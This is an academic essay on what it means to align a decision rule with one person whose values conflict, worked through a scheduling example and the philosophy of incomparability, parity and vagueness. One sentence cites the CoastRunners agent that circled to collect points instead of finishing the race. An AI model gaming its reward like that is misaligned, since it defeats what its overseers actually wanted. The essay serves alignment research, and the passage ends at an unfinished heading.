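# Aligning an automated decision rule with one person whose values are plural

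## What it means to align a decision rule with one person

AI alignment research tries to make automated systems act as people want, or as people's values require. In the simplest case, one system serves one person, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that researchers have tended to concentrate on this case. It is simple only if the person wants something definite. Most people care about several things, and occasionally two of them call for different choices. If both have authority for the person, meaning she would disown neither on reflection, it is an open question whether any fact settles which choice an aligned system would make.

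Philosophers have debated a version of this question that doesn't involve machines for decades, under the name "hard choices". Automation makes the question more pressing because a person deciding for herself can put off a conflict, or act first and make sense of it later, while a program needs a method for choosing among the options in advance.

### The rule and the standard

A *menu* M is the set of options available on one occasion. A *decision rule* is a fixed procedure, written as a function f, that takes a menu M and returns either an option in M or r, the act of handing the choice back to the person.

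We cannot tell from such a function alone whether it is aligned. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, calls alignment a "relational and evaluative judgment", which requires specifying for whom, to what degree and by what standard. For a single person, we still need a standard S, which her values determine. For each menu M, S picks out a set S(M) of aligned outputs, and the rule f is aligned with her if f(M) belongs to S(M) on every menu the rule meets.

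Some definitions are based on motives instead. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant who buys apples because they honestly believe the operator likes apples best is aligned in this sense, even if the operator prefers oranges. The purchase is a misaligned choice by the definition above. Either usage is defensible, but judging choices suits a scheduling program, which may have no real motives. Switching to motives also wouldn't avoid the difficulty. Christiano admits that the phrase "what H wants" (H is the operator) is even more problematic than "trying", and a program can hardly try to do what its operator wants on a matter where there is nothing in particular that she wants.

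### Ines and her four schedules

Ines lets a program arrange her weeks. Her three priorities are her father's care, her paid work and her health. A priority here is a value or aim that gives its own ranking of her options. Four schedules are possible for the coming week, with these scores from 0 to 10.

| Schedule | Father's care | Paid work | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 3 |
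| C | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 6 |

An option is *dominated* when another option on the menu beats it on at least one priority and matches or beats it on all the others. C beats D on all three priorities (4 to 3, 6 to 5, 7 to 6), so C dominates D. Nothing dominates the other three schedules, because each scores highest on one priority: A on her father's care, B on work, and C on health. Whether an option is dominated depends on what else is on the menu. Without C, D would not be dominated, because it beats A on work and health and beats B on health.

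Any two of the schedules A, B and C present a *conflict*, meaning that two priorities Ines stands behind rank them in opposite ways. A is better than B for her father and her health, but much worse for her work. C is better than A for her work and health, but worse for her father. B is better than C for her father and work, but worse for her health. The scores order the schedules within each column. A formula that adds scores across columns also treats a point of health as worth a point of work, which the scores alone do not justify, so it needs a separate defence.

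Engineers already build systems that discard dominated options without ranking the rest, a technique called Pareto optimisation. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a study of how to distribute donor livers in the United States. The researchers simulated hundreds of candidate policies, recorded total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance for each, and identified the dominated policies. They left the choice among the rest to the policy community.

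The table doesn't show, though, that Ines has no best schedule. Wang compares preventing the Holocaust with having a piece of cake. The cake wins on one objective, so neither option dominates the other, but nobody finds the choice hard. Perhaps B is likewise plainly best for Ines, all things considered, even though her objectives conflict.

The table also shows why the definition covers every menu, not just one. Suppose one rule always returns the schedule with the highest score for her father's care, and another does the same after discarding any schedule that scores below 5 on health. Both return A on this menu. If A's health score were 4 instead of 5, the first rule would still return A, but the second would return C. A rule's agreement with Ines in one week is therefore weak evidence that it is aligned with her. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) draws a related distinction between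 the decision an AI advisor recommends and the values it invokes in support, and notes that different values may support the same decision. For a decision rule, a difference in reasons doesn't need a separate check as long as it leads to different choices on some menu.

### Three things "well defined" can mean

To say that the aligned choice is well defined for Ines could be to make any of three claims:

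1. Her values fix some standard S.
2. S sorts every option on every menu into aligned or not aligned.
3. S leaves exactly one aligned option on each menu.

The first two claims can hold without the third. Let S be the standard "no dominated option". Her three rankings determine S, and S passes or fails every schedule she could be offered. On the present menu, A, B and C pass and D fails. Since three schedules pass, a rule that returns A and a rule that returns B can both be aligned with Ines. Showing that her values leave several choices open therefore refutes the third claim but not the first two.

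The second claim can fail as well. Suppose the standard is that a schedule must do enough for her father. A score of 9 is surely enough and 3 perhaps is not, but if Ines has no cut-off in mind, there may be no fact about whether B's 6 or C's 4 is enough. Uniqueness can also fail because too few options are aligned, rather than too many. Suppose an aligned schedule must be better overall than every other. If none of A, B and C is better than the other two (they might be equal, or not comparable in the ordinary way), then none of them is aligned. The only correct output would then be r, and only if the standard counts handing the choice back as correct.

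The distinction helps with a sceptical argument in Vinding's *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, which holds that the alignment problem is less well defined than many people think. Vinding separates disagreement among people from a second problem, which arises even for one person. He argues that a person's brain contains far too little information to rank more than a tiny fraction of the situations she might face, and that a little new knowledge can reverse her view of a dilemma. For example, he moved from classical to negative utilitarianism after meeting some arguments he had not considered. He concludes that her present preferences cannot determine a unique answer to the dilemmas of the far future.

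That seems right about the far future, where it counts against the third claim and probably the second. It doesn't count against the first, since Vinding accepts that coarse-grained values can still guide the rules people build into machines. The argument also depends on scale. Ines faces four schedules and twelve scores, and she can hold all of them in her head, so if her week has no unique aligned choice, the reason is not a shortage of information in her brain.

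What the standard is and whether anyone can discover it are separate questions. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 distinguish them in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, when they discuss theories on which a person's good is whatever a fully informed version of her would advise. Such a theory defines what is good for her, so it has to give an unambiguous answer in every case, whereas a technique for learning what she values only needs to be reasonably accurate. Ines might have a precise standard that no program could infer from her calendar. A program might also have complete information about her priorities that still doesn't determine a schedule.

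### Six targets, and the conflict each leaves open

The best-known list of candidates for what S should be built from is in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind. He considers six possible targets, mainly for the case of one person and one agent, and moves from each to the next because of some defect in it. Most of the defects he finds are different from the one that troubles Ines.

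If the agent is aligned with Ines's *instructions*, it does what she tells it to do. Gabriel worries that such an agent will take instructions too literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and an agent trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled to collect them and never finished the race. Suppose Ines tells the program to look after her father, keep her work going and protect her health. Even if the program understands exactly what she means, no schedule is best for all three.

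A rule aligned with Ines's *intentions* follows what she means rather than only what she says. But Gabriel, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, notes that intentions are typically partial plans, with details to fill in later. Ines may intend to be a good daughter and a reliable colleague without having formed any intention about what to do in a week when she cannot manage both.

*Revealed preferences* are the ones her behaviour shows. Gabriel objects that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and that people choose badly through ignorance or addiction, or because they have got used to having little. Conflict between her values makes her choices even harder to interpret. If Ines took a week like A in March and a week like B in April, she may have changed her mind, made a mistake, or simply had to pick, and the two choices alone don't show which.

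*Ideal preferences*, which Gabriel also calls informed preferences, are those Ines would have if she were rational and informed. This target looks more promising because information resolves many conflicts, but it need not resolve all of them. Gabriel cites Hume's view that full information and instrumental rationality are compatible with any ends. If so, they are presumably compatible with several ends that conflict. There may also be more than one informed Ines. crazy88 and Muehlhauser report the philosopher David Sobel's "too many voices" objection that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has a series of idealised selves who may give conflicting advice. Choosing one of them looks arbitrary, and combining them requires trade-offs, which was the original problem.

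*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is an early proposal to guide a powerful AI by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. It uses "spread" for cases in which this extrapolated wish is unpredictable and "muddle" for cases in which it contradicts itself. When spread and muddle together grow too large, an AI early in its development leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or else suspends itself or shuts down.

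Ines's *interests* are what is objectively good for her. According to Gabriel, the most widespread accounts of well-being have many parts, including physical health, security, autonomy and social relationships. Ines's conflict is almost a conflict between these parts.

That leaves *values*, meaning that the agent does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this. Gabriel favours a version that arranges principles in some order, and mentions Asimov's laws of robotics, which put the ban on harming humans above obedience and obedience above the robot's own survival. Such an order would settle Ines's week if she places her father's care strictly above everything else, and the answer would be A. But she may hold all three values without holding any such order. This does not refute Gabriel, whose main concern is finding fair principles for people who disagree.

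Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, come closer to stating the gap. They call the dominant view of alignment with one person "preference matching", meaning that the system should satisfy her preferences as far as possible. They object that it is unclear what alignment means once those preferences change or conflict across contexts. They would instead align the system with the role of a good assistant, who admits that some choices are hard, helps the person see what is at stake and does not pretend to know which option is better. They also concede that in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people trade one value against another without much trouble. A weekly schedule can look like one of those settings, but not when it has to include care for her father.

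### Neither disagreement nor ignorance

Much of the recent literature on plural values concerns differences between people. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a shift in this literature from merging everyone's values into one ordering towards letting different stakeholders set their own targets. One way to do this is to give each person an AI fitted to her. *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* (2024) points out in a footnote that this remedy assumes each individual has a stable and precise set of values for the AI to adapt to. Personalisation lets two people who want different weeks each have one, but Ines already has her own program and must still fit her competing values into a single week.

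Researchers are actively working on personalisation that accounts for several values per person. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) gives the example of a user who strongly prioritises achievement, self-direction and control of resources, cares moderately about being dependable, and gives about average importance to caring for others. In this example, the researchers steered the model's response towards achievement and self-direction. A profile like this records how strongly a person holds each value, but someone still has to decide what to do when achievement and dependability support different answers.

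LaCroix's framework has the same gap. It treats conflict among the people a system serves as a separate axis from errors in the system's objective. Conflict within one person would have to fall under the objective, where the definition compares the system's objective function with the person's "true objective", but Ines may not have a single true objective.

Ines's problem is not simply a lack of knowledge either. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Fred lacks one fact, and a helper who has it can work out which box he would want. Ines already knows what each schedule would do for her father, her work and her health, and she may still be unable to say which is best. Wang makes the point with Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. The choice would have stayed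 hard even if he could have predicted exactly how much each option would achieve. A minority of philosophers disagree and hold that such cases do have a best option, which the person cannot identify. If they are right, Ines's problem is ignorance after all, but more facts about the schedules would not cure it.

S could be any of five standards: the rule returns her best option, never returns a dominated option, returns an acceptable option (one her values do not rule out), hands a conflicted choice back to her, or returns the choice she would have reached herself.

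## Which of a person's priorities count, and how they are counted

Each of these standards needs a list of Ines's priorities. Suppose that besides caring about her father's care, her work and her health, she craves online poker. She loathes the habit and has closed two accounts, but she still plays for three hours whenever a Thursday evening is free. A program that learned only from her calendar might add a fourth column to the table for poker and keep her Thursday evenings free for it.

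Gabriel distrusted revealed preferences partly because of addiction, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds impulse and social pressure as reasons. When someone puts career before relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from other people. Some economists exclude choices made under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction, but the preferences themselves don't determine which conditions are ancillary, so somebody still has to decide. These approaches lack an account of when a priority has authority for the person.

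### What gives a priority authority

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Ines wants to play poker, which is a first-order desire. She also wants that desire not to move her, which is a second-order desire. Frankfurt calls it a *second-order volition* when a person wants a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves her to act. *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, describes a "wanton" as someone who has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which desire moves them to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict does care, but takes the drug anyway. Ines is in the addict's position on Thursdays, so on this account her program should leave poker out.

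Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is only one more desire. As Binder summarises the objection, Frankfurt fails to explain what gives such desires the special status of being the person's own. Watson looked instead to what the agent values, meaning what she judges worth doing or having. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but sees no good in doing so, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. The two philosophers also disagree about where reflection starts. Frankfurt's agent sides with some of the desires she already has, while Watson's agent asks which course of action is worth taking and may value one she has never desired. For example, Ines can value a dental check-up without any desire for one.

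Michael Bratman appeals to standing policies about which desires to treat as reasons in deliberation. Ines has a policy of giving no weight to her craving for poker and another of giving weight to her father's needs. Bratman argues that such policies have authority because, like plans, they keep a person's conduct coherent over time. This makes them steadier than second-order desires. If Ines talks herself into poker one Thursday and for an hour is glad to want it, Frankfurt's test may give a different result during that hour, but her policy has not changed.

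All three accounts can therefore exclude poker, but they help much less with Ines's commitments to her father and her work, both of which she endorses. Greenspan, describing an addicted smoker in Frankfurt's terms, admits assuming that the smoker has committed herself decisively at the upper level. Ines has done that about poker, but she wants to be moved by both of her other desires, and the week has too few hours for both. Frankfurt saw in 1971 that unresolved conflict among second-order desires could leave a person with no volition on the matter. Scanlon notes that in later articles Frankfurt asks which of these higher-order attitudes the agent identifies with wholeheartedly. Frankfurt also came to distinguish expelling a desire from giving two desires places in one order. Ines has expelled her desire for poker, but she still needs an order for the other two. Wholeheartedness describes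 someone who has found such an order, but it doesn't explain how to find one.

Watson assumes from the start that a person's values are ordered. He defines them as the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, yield a judgment about what to do all things considered. If Ines's considerations yield no such judgment this week, she doesn't fit the definition, though she surely has values. Bratman's account helps more because a person can adopt a policy for the conflict itself, such as putting off work when her father is ill. A program could follow such a policy. But if Ines has never adopted one, the aligned schedule would depend on a decision she hasn't made.

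### One value underneath, or several

Perhaps the conflict between Ines's columns is superficial because care, work and health all serve one further value. Monists believe there is only one ultimate value, and pluralists believe there are several, which do not reduce to each other or to a "supervalue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) separates this dispute from the near-truism that people face plural values when they choose. A monist can accept that Ines cares about three things. On this view, each schedule gives her some care, work and health, which together produce well-being, and the best schedule is the one that produces the most well-being.

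The pluralist Isaiah Berlin argued that goods such as liberty and equality conflict fundamentally. He wrote mainly about politics, but Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker found evidence for plural values in what a single person can reasonably regret about her choices.

Suppose B is Ines's best schedule and she knows it. She follows it, and on Sunday she regrets missing the time with her father that A would have given her. In the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, Johnson explains Stocker's argument that if the good she gave up were just a smaller amount of the good she got, B would lack nothing that A offered, and she would have nothing to regret. Since her regret is rational, the extra work and the afternoon with her father must be different kinds of good.

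Stocker (1996) restricts the argument to cases where a person rationally regrets doing one act rather than another that she could have done, even though she believes she chose rightly. He excludes wishing the week had more hours and regretting weakness of will, and agrees that neither requires plural values.

Hurka (1996), himself a moderate pluralist, denies that even the restricted argument works. He thinks the lost good only has to be a different *instance* of a good for someone to regret it. If you give ten units of pleasure to one person when you could have given five to another, the ten don't contain the five, so you can regret the second person's loss even if pleasure is the only value. The same is true of pleasures at different times, and of the pleasures of eating bagels and discussing philosophy. On his view, a person should divide her attitudes in proportion to the goods, which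 leaves some for the lesser good. Hooker (1996) finds this argument conclusive.

Stocker replies that a mere difference between instances can't be enough to make regret rational. He thinks it would not be rational to regret having watched the film *Fargo* at one Manhattan cinema rather than another if the pleasure would have been exactly the same. When it matters whose pleasure it is, he argues, each person is a separate source of value and the theory is no longer monist. Hurka answers that this begs the question. He counts a theory as monist if it gives one uniform explanation of why all good things are good, whatever it implies about regret.

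McIntyre (1996) raises another objection to Hurka, who had said that the forgone outcome is at least better for the person who missed out. By Hurka's account, she objects that this is a mistake because it considers only part of the relevant information about the outcome. Hurka isn't sure that she is wrong, but he points out that pluralists do the same. For example, when Ines thinks that A was better for her father, she also leaves out her work.

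Hurka seems right that regret alone doesn't prove pluralism. Even with the cinema example, though, monists must still explain which differences between instances make regret appropriate. If the single value is Ines's own well-being, her regret on Sunday should be about what she missed, but it is more likely to be about her father eating alone. A monist can count everyone's well-being instead, but must then explain why her father's should weigh more with her than a stranger's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that well-being may be a collective name for pleasure, health, a sense of achievement and so on. If it is, a theory that recognises only well-being is not really monist.

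Pluralists have to explain how Ines could have arrived at B. Thomas Nagel's answer is judgment, the faculty Aristotle called practical wisdom, which shows itself in particular decisions rather than general principles. Critics find this faculty mysterious, and it is little help to someone who has to write the rule in advance. Stocker suggests comparing options under a broader category. A person torn between lying on a beach and discussing philosophy can ask which would be the better way to spend the day. People do think like this, but Stocker doesn't explain how they weigh one option against another within the category, and he denies that he owes such an account, though a program would need one.

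### Plural values and a complete ranking

One of Stocker's conditions is that Ines believes B was the right choice. The best-known argument for plural values therefore starts from two options she has already ranked, so plurality alone can't make options unranked.

The philosopher Ruth Chang calls two items *incommensurable* if they share no unit for precise comparison, and *incomparable* if no relation such as "better than" or "as good as" holds between them. Incommensurable items can still be comparable, so values without a common measure may still have an order. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) starts from Berlin's claim that fundamental values have no common measure, and concludes too quickly that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. Spizzirri's reason is that a utility function orders all outcomes by assigning them numbers, and that value pluralism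 denies that such an order exists.

Suppose Ines puts her father's care strictly first, uses health only to break ties, and uses work to break any that remain. She has three separate values and no exchange rate between them, but she can still rank all four schedules in the order A, B, C, D. Assigning them the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives a utility function for this menu. Williams called it "utterly baseless" to assume that people cannot weigh two considerations without a third to measure them by. Like Berlin, he also believed that some conflicts have no rational resolution. If they were right, Spizzirri's conclusion may well follow, but from those conflicts rather than from the number of values.

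Having only one value does not guarantee a ranking either. Suppose that things are good for a person only because she desires them. She may desire a hot bath and a doughnut for different qualities and be unable to choose between them. Ines's week could therefore stay unsettled even if philosophers resolved the dispute between monists and pluralists.

### How many columns the table should have

A complete ranking may also depend on how finely the priorities are divided. The simplest way to combine Ines's scores is to add them with equal weights. That gives A 16, B 18, C 17 and D 14, so B wins. But if "health" is split into "sleep" and "fitness", and each schedule keeps its old health score in both new columns, C wins, although nothing Ines cares about has changed. Splitting her father's care into "his meals" and "his company" in the same way makes A the winner.

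| Columns, equally weighted | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care, work, health | 16 | 18 | 17 | 14 | B |
| Health split in two | 21 | 21 | 24 | 20 | C |
| Care split in two | 25 | 24 | 21 | 17 | A |
| Work split in two | 18 | 27 | 23 | 19 | B |

Whoever draws up the columns can thus make any schedule except D win without changing a score or a weight. Splitting a column in two has the same effect as doubling its weight. With *k* identical columns for health, B totals 15 + 3*k* and C totals 10 + 7*k*, so C overtakes B once *k* exceeds 1.25.

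The obvious repair is to split the weight along with the column, giving half to sleep and half to fitness. This puts B back on top, as in the first row of the table, but it assumes that the original three columns were the right ones to weight equally. If the program had started with four columns and then merged sleep and fitness into "health", the same repair would give "health" a weight of two and make C the winner. Equal weighting is therefore not neutral, because it depends on how Ines's concerns are divided into columns.

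The literature on combining one person's priorities addresses this problem only briefly. *Plural identities and preference formation* (Binder, 2014) examines "imposition", where one part of a person's identity settles her overall preference whenever it prefers one option to another. Binder notes that the economist David Kelsey had discussed how counter-intuitive this becomes when the parts, which he called objectives, are very narrow. A person recovering from an illness might sensibly let her health settle everything, but it would be odd to let her sleep do so, even though the formal condition is the same and only the width of the objective differs.

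Binder's framework can divide identity into broad or narrow dimensions. A person in the model can be both Buddhist and Christian if the two religions are separate dimensions, but not if they fall under a single dimension of religious belief. So the division affects which combinations of values she can have, as well as how much each value counts.

One possible principle for choosing the right division is to keep dividing until each column holds a single value. Health looks like a collective name, so it would have to be split, but Stocker and Hurka disagree even about whether one person's pleasure and another's are two kinds of good or one. Hurka adds that if the longer and shorter lists otherwise have the same implications, the choice between them has little moral interest. If he is right, a rule that changes Ines's schedule depending on which list it uses is responding to a difference that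 matters little morally.

Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz (2023) argue that overall value can't change unless some dimension of value changes too. So if adding pleasure to a life makes the life worse by unbalancing it, balance must itself be a dimension. This constraint can show that a list of dimensions is incomplete, but not that two dimensions on the list count the same thing twice.

Merging columns that always agree would remove the duplicates in the table. But sleep and fitness may agree on this week's four schedules and differ on next week's. The two columns would then be merged only in some weeks, and health would count double in the others.

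The most promising principle again appeals to Ines's authority and divides her concerns as she does on reflection. If her policy is to protect her health, and sleep and fitness matter to her only as parts of it, the program should count health once. If she cares about each for its own sake, a single column for health leaves something out. The division matters even under the modest standard that rejects only dominated options. Copying a column exactly never changes which options are dominated, but splitting one into distinct concerns can. Suppose that C's 7 for health is the average of a 5 for sleep and a 9 for fitness, while D scores 6 on both. After the split, D scores higher than C on sleep, so C no longer dominates D, and D, the only schedule the standard ruled out, becomes permissible. Ines may have no settled view about whether sleep matters to her separately, in which case there may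 be no fact about whether D is dominated.

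## Better, worse, equal, or none of these

Suppose Ines has settled which columns belong in the table, and only schedules A and B are available this week. A gives her father more care and is a little better for her health, while B protects her job. After studying both, she cannot say that either is better, but she wouldn't call them equally good. Philosophers explain such cases in at least six ways, and the choice of explanation sometimes affects what her program should do.

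### A common unit and an overall ranking

Incommensurable values share no common unit. Two options are *unranked* when neither is better overall and they are not equally good. These ideas are easy to confuse because philosophers use "incommensurable" for what Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls a "jumble of loosely related ideas". Wang and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, for example, apply it to unranked options.

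A strict order of priorities can rank options whose values share no unit, as it did for Ines's four schedules. Options can also remain unranked even when the goods involved share a unit. Suppose well-being came in units, and A would give Ines's father six more units than B, while B would give Ines ten more than A. She might still be unable to rank the schedules, because the unit doesn't determine how much her father's well-being should matter to her compared with her own. Only a unit of overall value, which already included everything that matters to her, would rule out unranked options. But to assume that such a unit exists is to assume that Ines has a complete ranking.

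A comparison must also be made in some respect, which Chang calls the "covering consideration" in *Hard Choices* (2017). For Ines, it is how good the week is, taking all three priorities into account.

### Sartre's student and the small improvement

The standard example is Sartre's student, torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, who had already lost a son to the war. On Chang's reading, Sartre thought that no reasons or values exist before we choose, so nothing could have guided the student. Most philosophers who borrow the example assume instead that fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother were both valuable, and ask how the two options compare.

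The difficulty of a choice doesn't show that its options are unranked. In *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard forces a mother to decide which of her two children will live. Her options may be equally bad, with two equally strong obligations in conflict.

The *small-improvement test* distinguishes unranked options from equal ones. Wang imagines that the student could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought. If his options had been equal, this gain should have made leaving the better choice, but he would probably feel as torn as before.

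For Ines, let A+ be schedule A with an evening walk added, which raises its health score from 5 to 6. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good, which makes them unranked.

Joseph Raz's version, about a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, is probably the best known, though a similar argument about preferences dates from the 1950s.

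A+ dominates A, so it is hard to deny that A+ is better. This step can go wrong only if the added improvement is irrelevant to the comparison. Chang criticises versions that add an arbitrary sweetener, such as a dollar, to an option that has nothing to do with money. The walk is relevant because health is one of Ines's priorities.

The principle about equality is also hard to deny if "equally good" means exactly equal, but in everyday speech it rarely does. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) imagine the chair of a hiring committee saying that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be pedantic to reply that one candidate's CV would have been better than the other's if that candidate had taught a single extra class. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl suspect that people apply a loose standard when they judge that neither A nor B is better, and switch to a strict one when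 they notice that A+ beats A. If so, no single standard makes all the premises true.

The claim that neither schedule is better faces a simpler objection, which is that one of them may be better without Ines knowing it. Chang replies with a case in which ignorance seems impossible. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet. You are the authority on what tastes better to you right now, so there seems to be no fact you could be missing. Chang adds that practical certainty is enough for deciding what to do. For example, we are practically certain that we turned off the kitchen lights when we are sure enough that going back to check would be irrational.

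This reply is weaker than it looks. Chang allows a margin of error in judgments of taste, and recommends a bigger improvement (two dollops of cream and some cinnamon) if the first one falls within it. But the margin may be wider when comparing pie with sorbet than when comparing pie with pie, so an obvious improvement to the pie might still be too small to settle the comparison with the sorbet. Ines also has less authority over how good a week is for her father than over what tastes good to her.

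A different objection to the claim that A+ is not better than B is that "better" may be vague, as "bald" is. Some men are borderline bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle whether they are bald. According to *The small improvement argument* (2008), the argument fails to distinguish incomparable options from options whose comparison is vague in this way. Gustafsson (2013) also thinks the argument fails because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate.

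Vagueness could mislead Ines, as a calculation shows. Suppose the program multiplies each schedule's care score by a weight *w*, then adds the scores for work and health. A totals 9*w* + 7, A+ totals 9*w* + 8 and B totals 6*w* + 12. Suppose also that *w* lies between 1 and 2, but her values are too vague to fix it more exactly.

| Weight on care | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Between 1 and 4/3 | B, A+, A |
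| Between 4/3 and 5/3 | A+, B, A |
| Between 5/3 and 2 | A+, A, B |

At every exact weight except 5/3, either A or B is better. At 5/3 they tie, and A+ beats B. No single weight makes all the premises true. But the claim that neither A nor B is better is true at 5/3, and the claim that A+ is not better than B is true at every weight up to 4/3. Each premise is true at some weight, so Ines could be tempted to accept them all.

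The small-improvement argument shows that A and B are not exactly equal, if we grant its premises. But people would find those premises plausible whether A and B were incomparable, vaguely ranked, or ranked in a way that nobody can detect, so we need other reasons to choose between these explanations.

### No relation, or a fourth one

Raz accepts the argument and concludes that neither option is better and that they aren't equal. He also offers a reason to expect this. Many people would be insulted if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz thinks this is partly because having companionship requires refusing to weigh it against money. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Ines might feel the same about trading visits to her father for paid hours. If so, a program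 that set an exchange rate between them would misrepresent what the visits are to her.

Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That may be a problem for a general theory of value, but it is much less of a problem here, because the standard for aligning a program with Ines already depends on her commitments.

Defenders of incomparability disagree with Chang about whether a choice between incomparable options can be rational. Raz thinks that good reasons can support each option, so choosing either is justified. The economist Amartya Sen's *maximisation* also allows either choice, since it requires only that the chosen option be no worse than any other. Chang holds that a rational choice needs some positive relation between the options. She says that people "plump" between incomparable options, selecting one without reasons to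 guide them and without exercising rational agency.

Raz imagines that a pear and a banana are incomparable, and says that wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it. Chang answers that if the desire matters, it should already have counted when we compared the fruits, and might have made the pear better. Counting it afterwards either counts it twice or changes the question. This is a good objection to Raz's account of how a want could favour the pear, but he may not need that account. He could say that both fruits are permissible and that nothing further has to favour the one you choose.

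Chang's own explanation is *parity*, a fourth way for two options to be comparable, besides one being better than, worse than or equal to the other. She describes it by whether the difference in value between the options is zero and whether it favours one of them. The difference between lemon sorbet and a saucer of mud favours the sorbet, and the difference between the sorbet and itself is zero. Lemon sorbet and apple pie differ in tastiness by more than zero, but the difference favours neither. Chang thinks this is possible because values have qualities as well as quantities, so we shouldn't assume that they are structured like lengths or weights.

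The *chaining argument* is meant to show that such options are comparable. It uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang thinks that when two things are very different in kind, a small difference in one dimension cannot make them incomparable if they were comparable before. If so, Mozart is comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on all the way to Michelangelo. But neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and the small-improvement argument suggests that they are not equally creative, which leaves a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

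We can build the same chain for Ines. If we lower A's care score from 9 to 6 and its health score from 5 to 3, B dominates the resulting schedule, so the two are comparable. We then restore the lost points a tenth at a time. After fifty steps we are back at A, and by Chang's principle no step made the schedule incomparable with B.

However, the principle resembles the one behind the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. If comparability is vague, each step can look harmless even though the series crosses from comparable to incomparable. The chain therefore gives some support to parity, but it won't persuade anyone who suspects that comparability is vague.

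### One ranking, vague or hidden

John Broome thinks that vagueness explains all supposed cases of incomparability. He considers improving A step by step until it is plainly better than B. A defender of incomparability believes that somewhere in this series is a zone of versions for which "B is better" and "this version is better" are both false. Because "better" is vague, the zone should have no sharp upper boundary. So there should be some version, A\*, for which it is false that B is better, but neither true nor false that A\* is better.

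Here Broome applies his *collapsing principle*. Suppose it is false that B is better than A\* but not false that A\* is better than B. The principle then implies that A\* *is* better than B. This has some appeal, since there is some reason to put A\* first and none to put B first. But if A\* is better, it was not a borderline case, so the zone cannot have a blurred edge. Since a sharp edge is implausible, Broome concludes that there is no zone and that, throughout the middle of the series, it is indeterminate which option is better.

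The principle has counterexamples. Dorr and colleagues imagine artisans soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, at a moment when it is borderline whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it isn't definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. Both results could hold only if part of the crown belonged to the statue and part didn't, which is not the case.

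Vagueness can still explain Ines's difficulty without the collapsing principle. Everyone agrees that vague words exist, and if vagueness accounts for all the cases, we don't need to add a fourth relation or gaps in value. Gustafsson, who has his own counterexample to Broome's principle, is among those who think indeterminacy undermines the small-improvement argument.

Chang thinks this makes hard choices too easy. She argues that if it were merely indeterminate what to do, choosing arbitrarily would always be rational, yet Sartre's student still had something to think about. Dorr and colleagues answer that people feel similarly perplexed about judgments that are certainly vague, such as which career is the first good one in a gradually improving series. Their answer doesn't explain why a coin toss seems so inappropriate for the student. Perhaps the stakes explain it, since Wang notes that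 a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona can also be hard, and nobody minds if we make that choice arbitrarily.

*Epistemicists* about value, who are a minority, think that a ranking exists but we can't tell what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes such a view to Forrester (2022). This view explains failures of the small-improvement test without adding a new relation to better, worse and equal. If you can't tell whether the crowd in a square is larger than the crowd in a stadium, ten more people in the square won't help you decide, although one crowd may well be larger.

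It is less clear what would make one weight on her father's care the true one. If Ines's commitments and considered judgments are compatible with both a weight of 1.6 and a weight of 1.7, an epistemicist has to say that something else determines which is correct. Dorr and colleagues reply that an exact weight is no more incredible than other consequences of familiar views about vagueness, such as that a single cent can separate a good career from one that isn't good. That makes a hidden ranking possible but gives us little reason to believe in one.

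### Several permissible rankings

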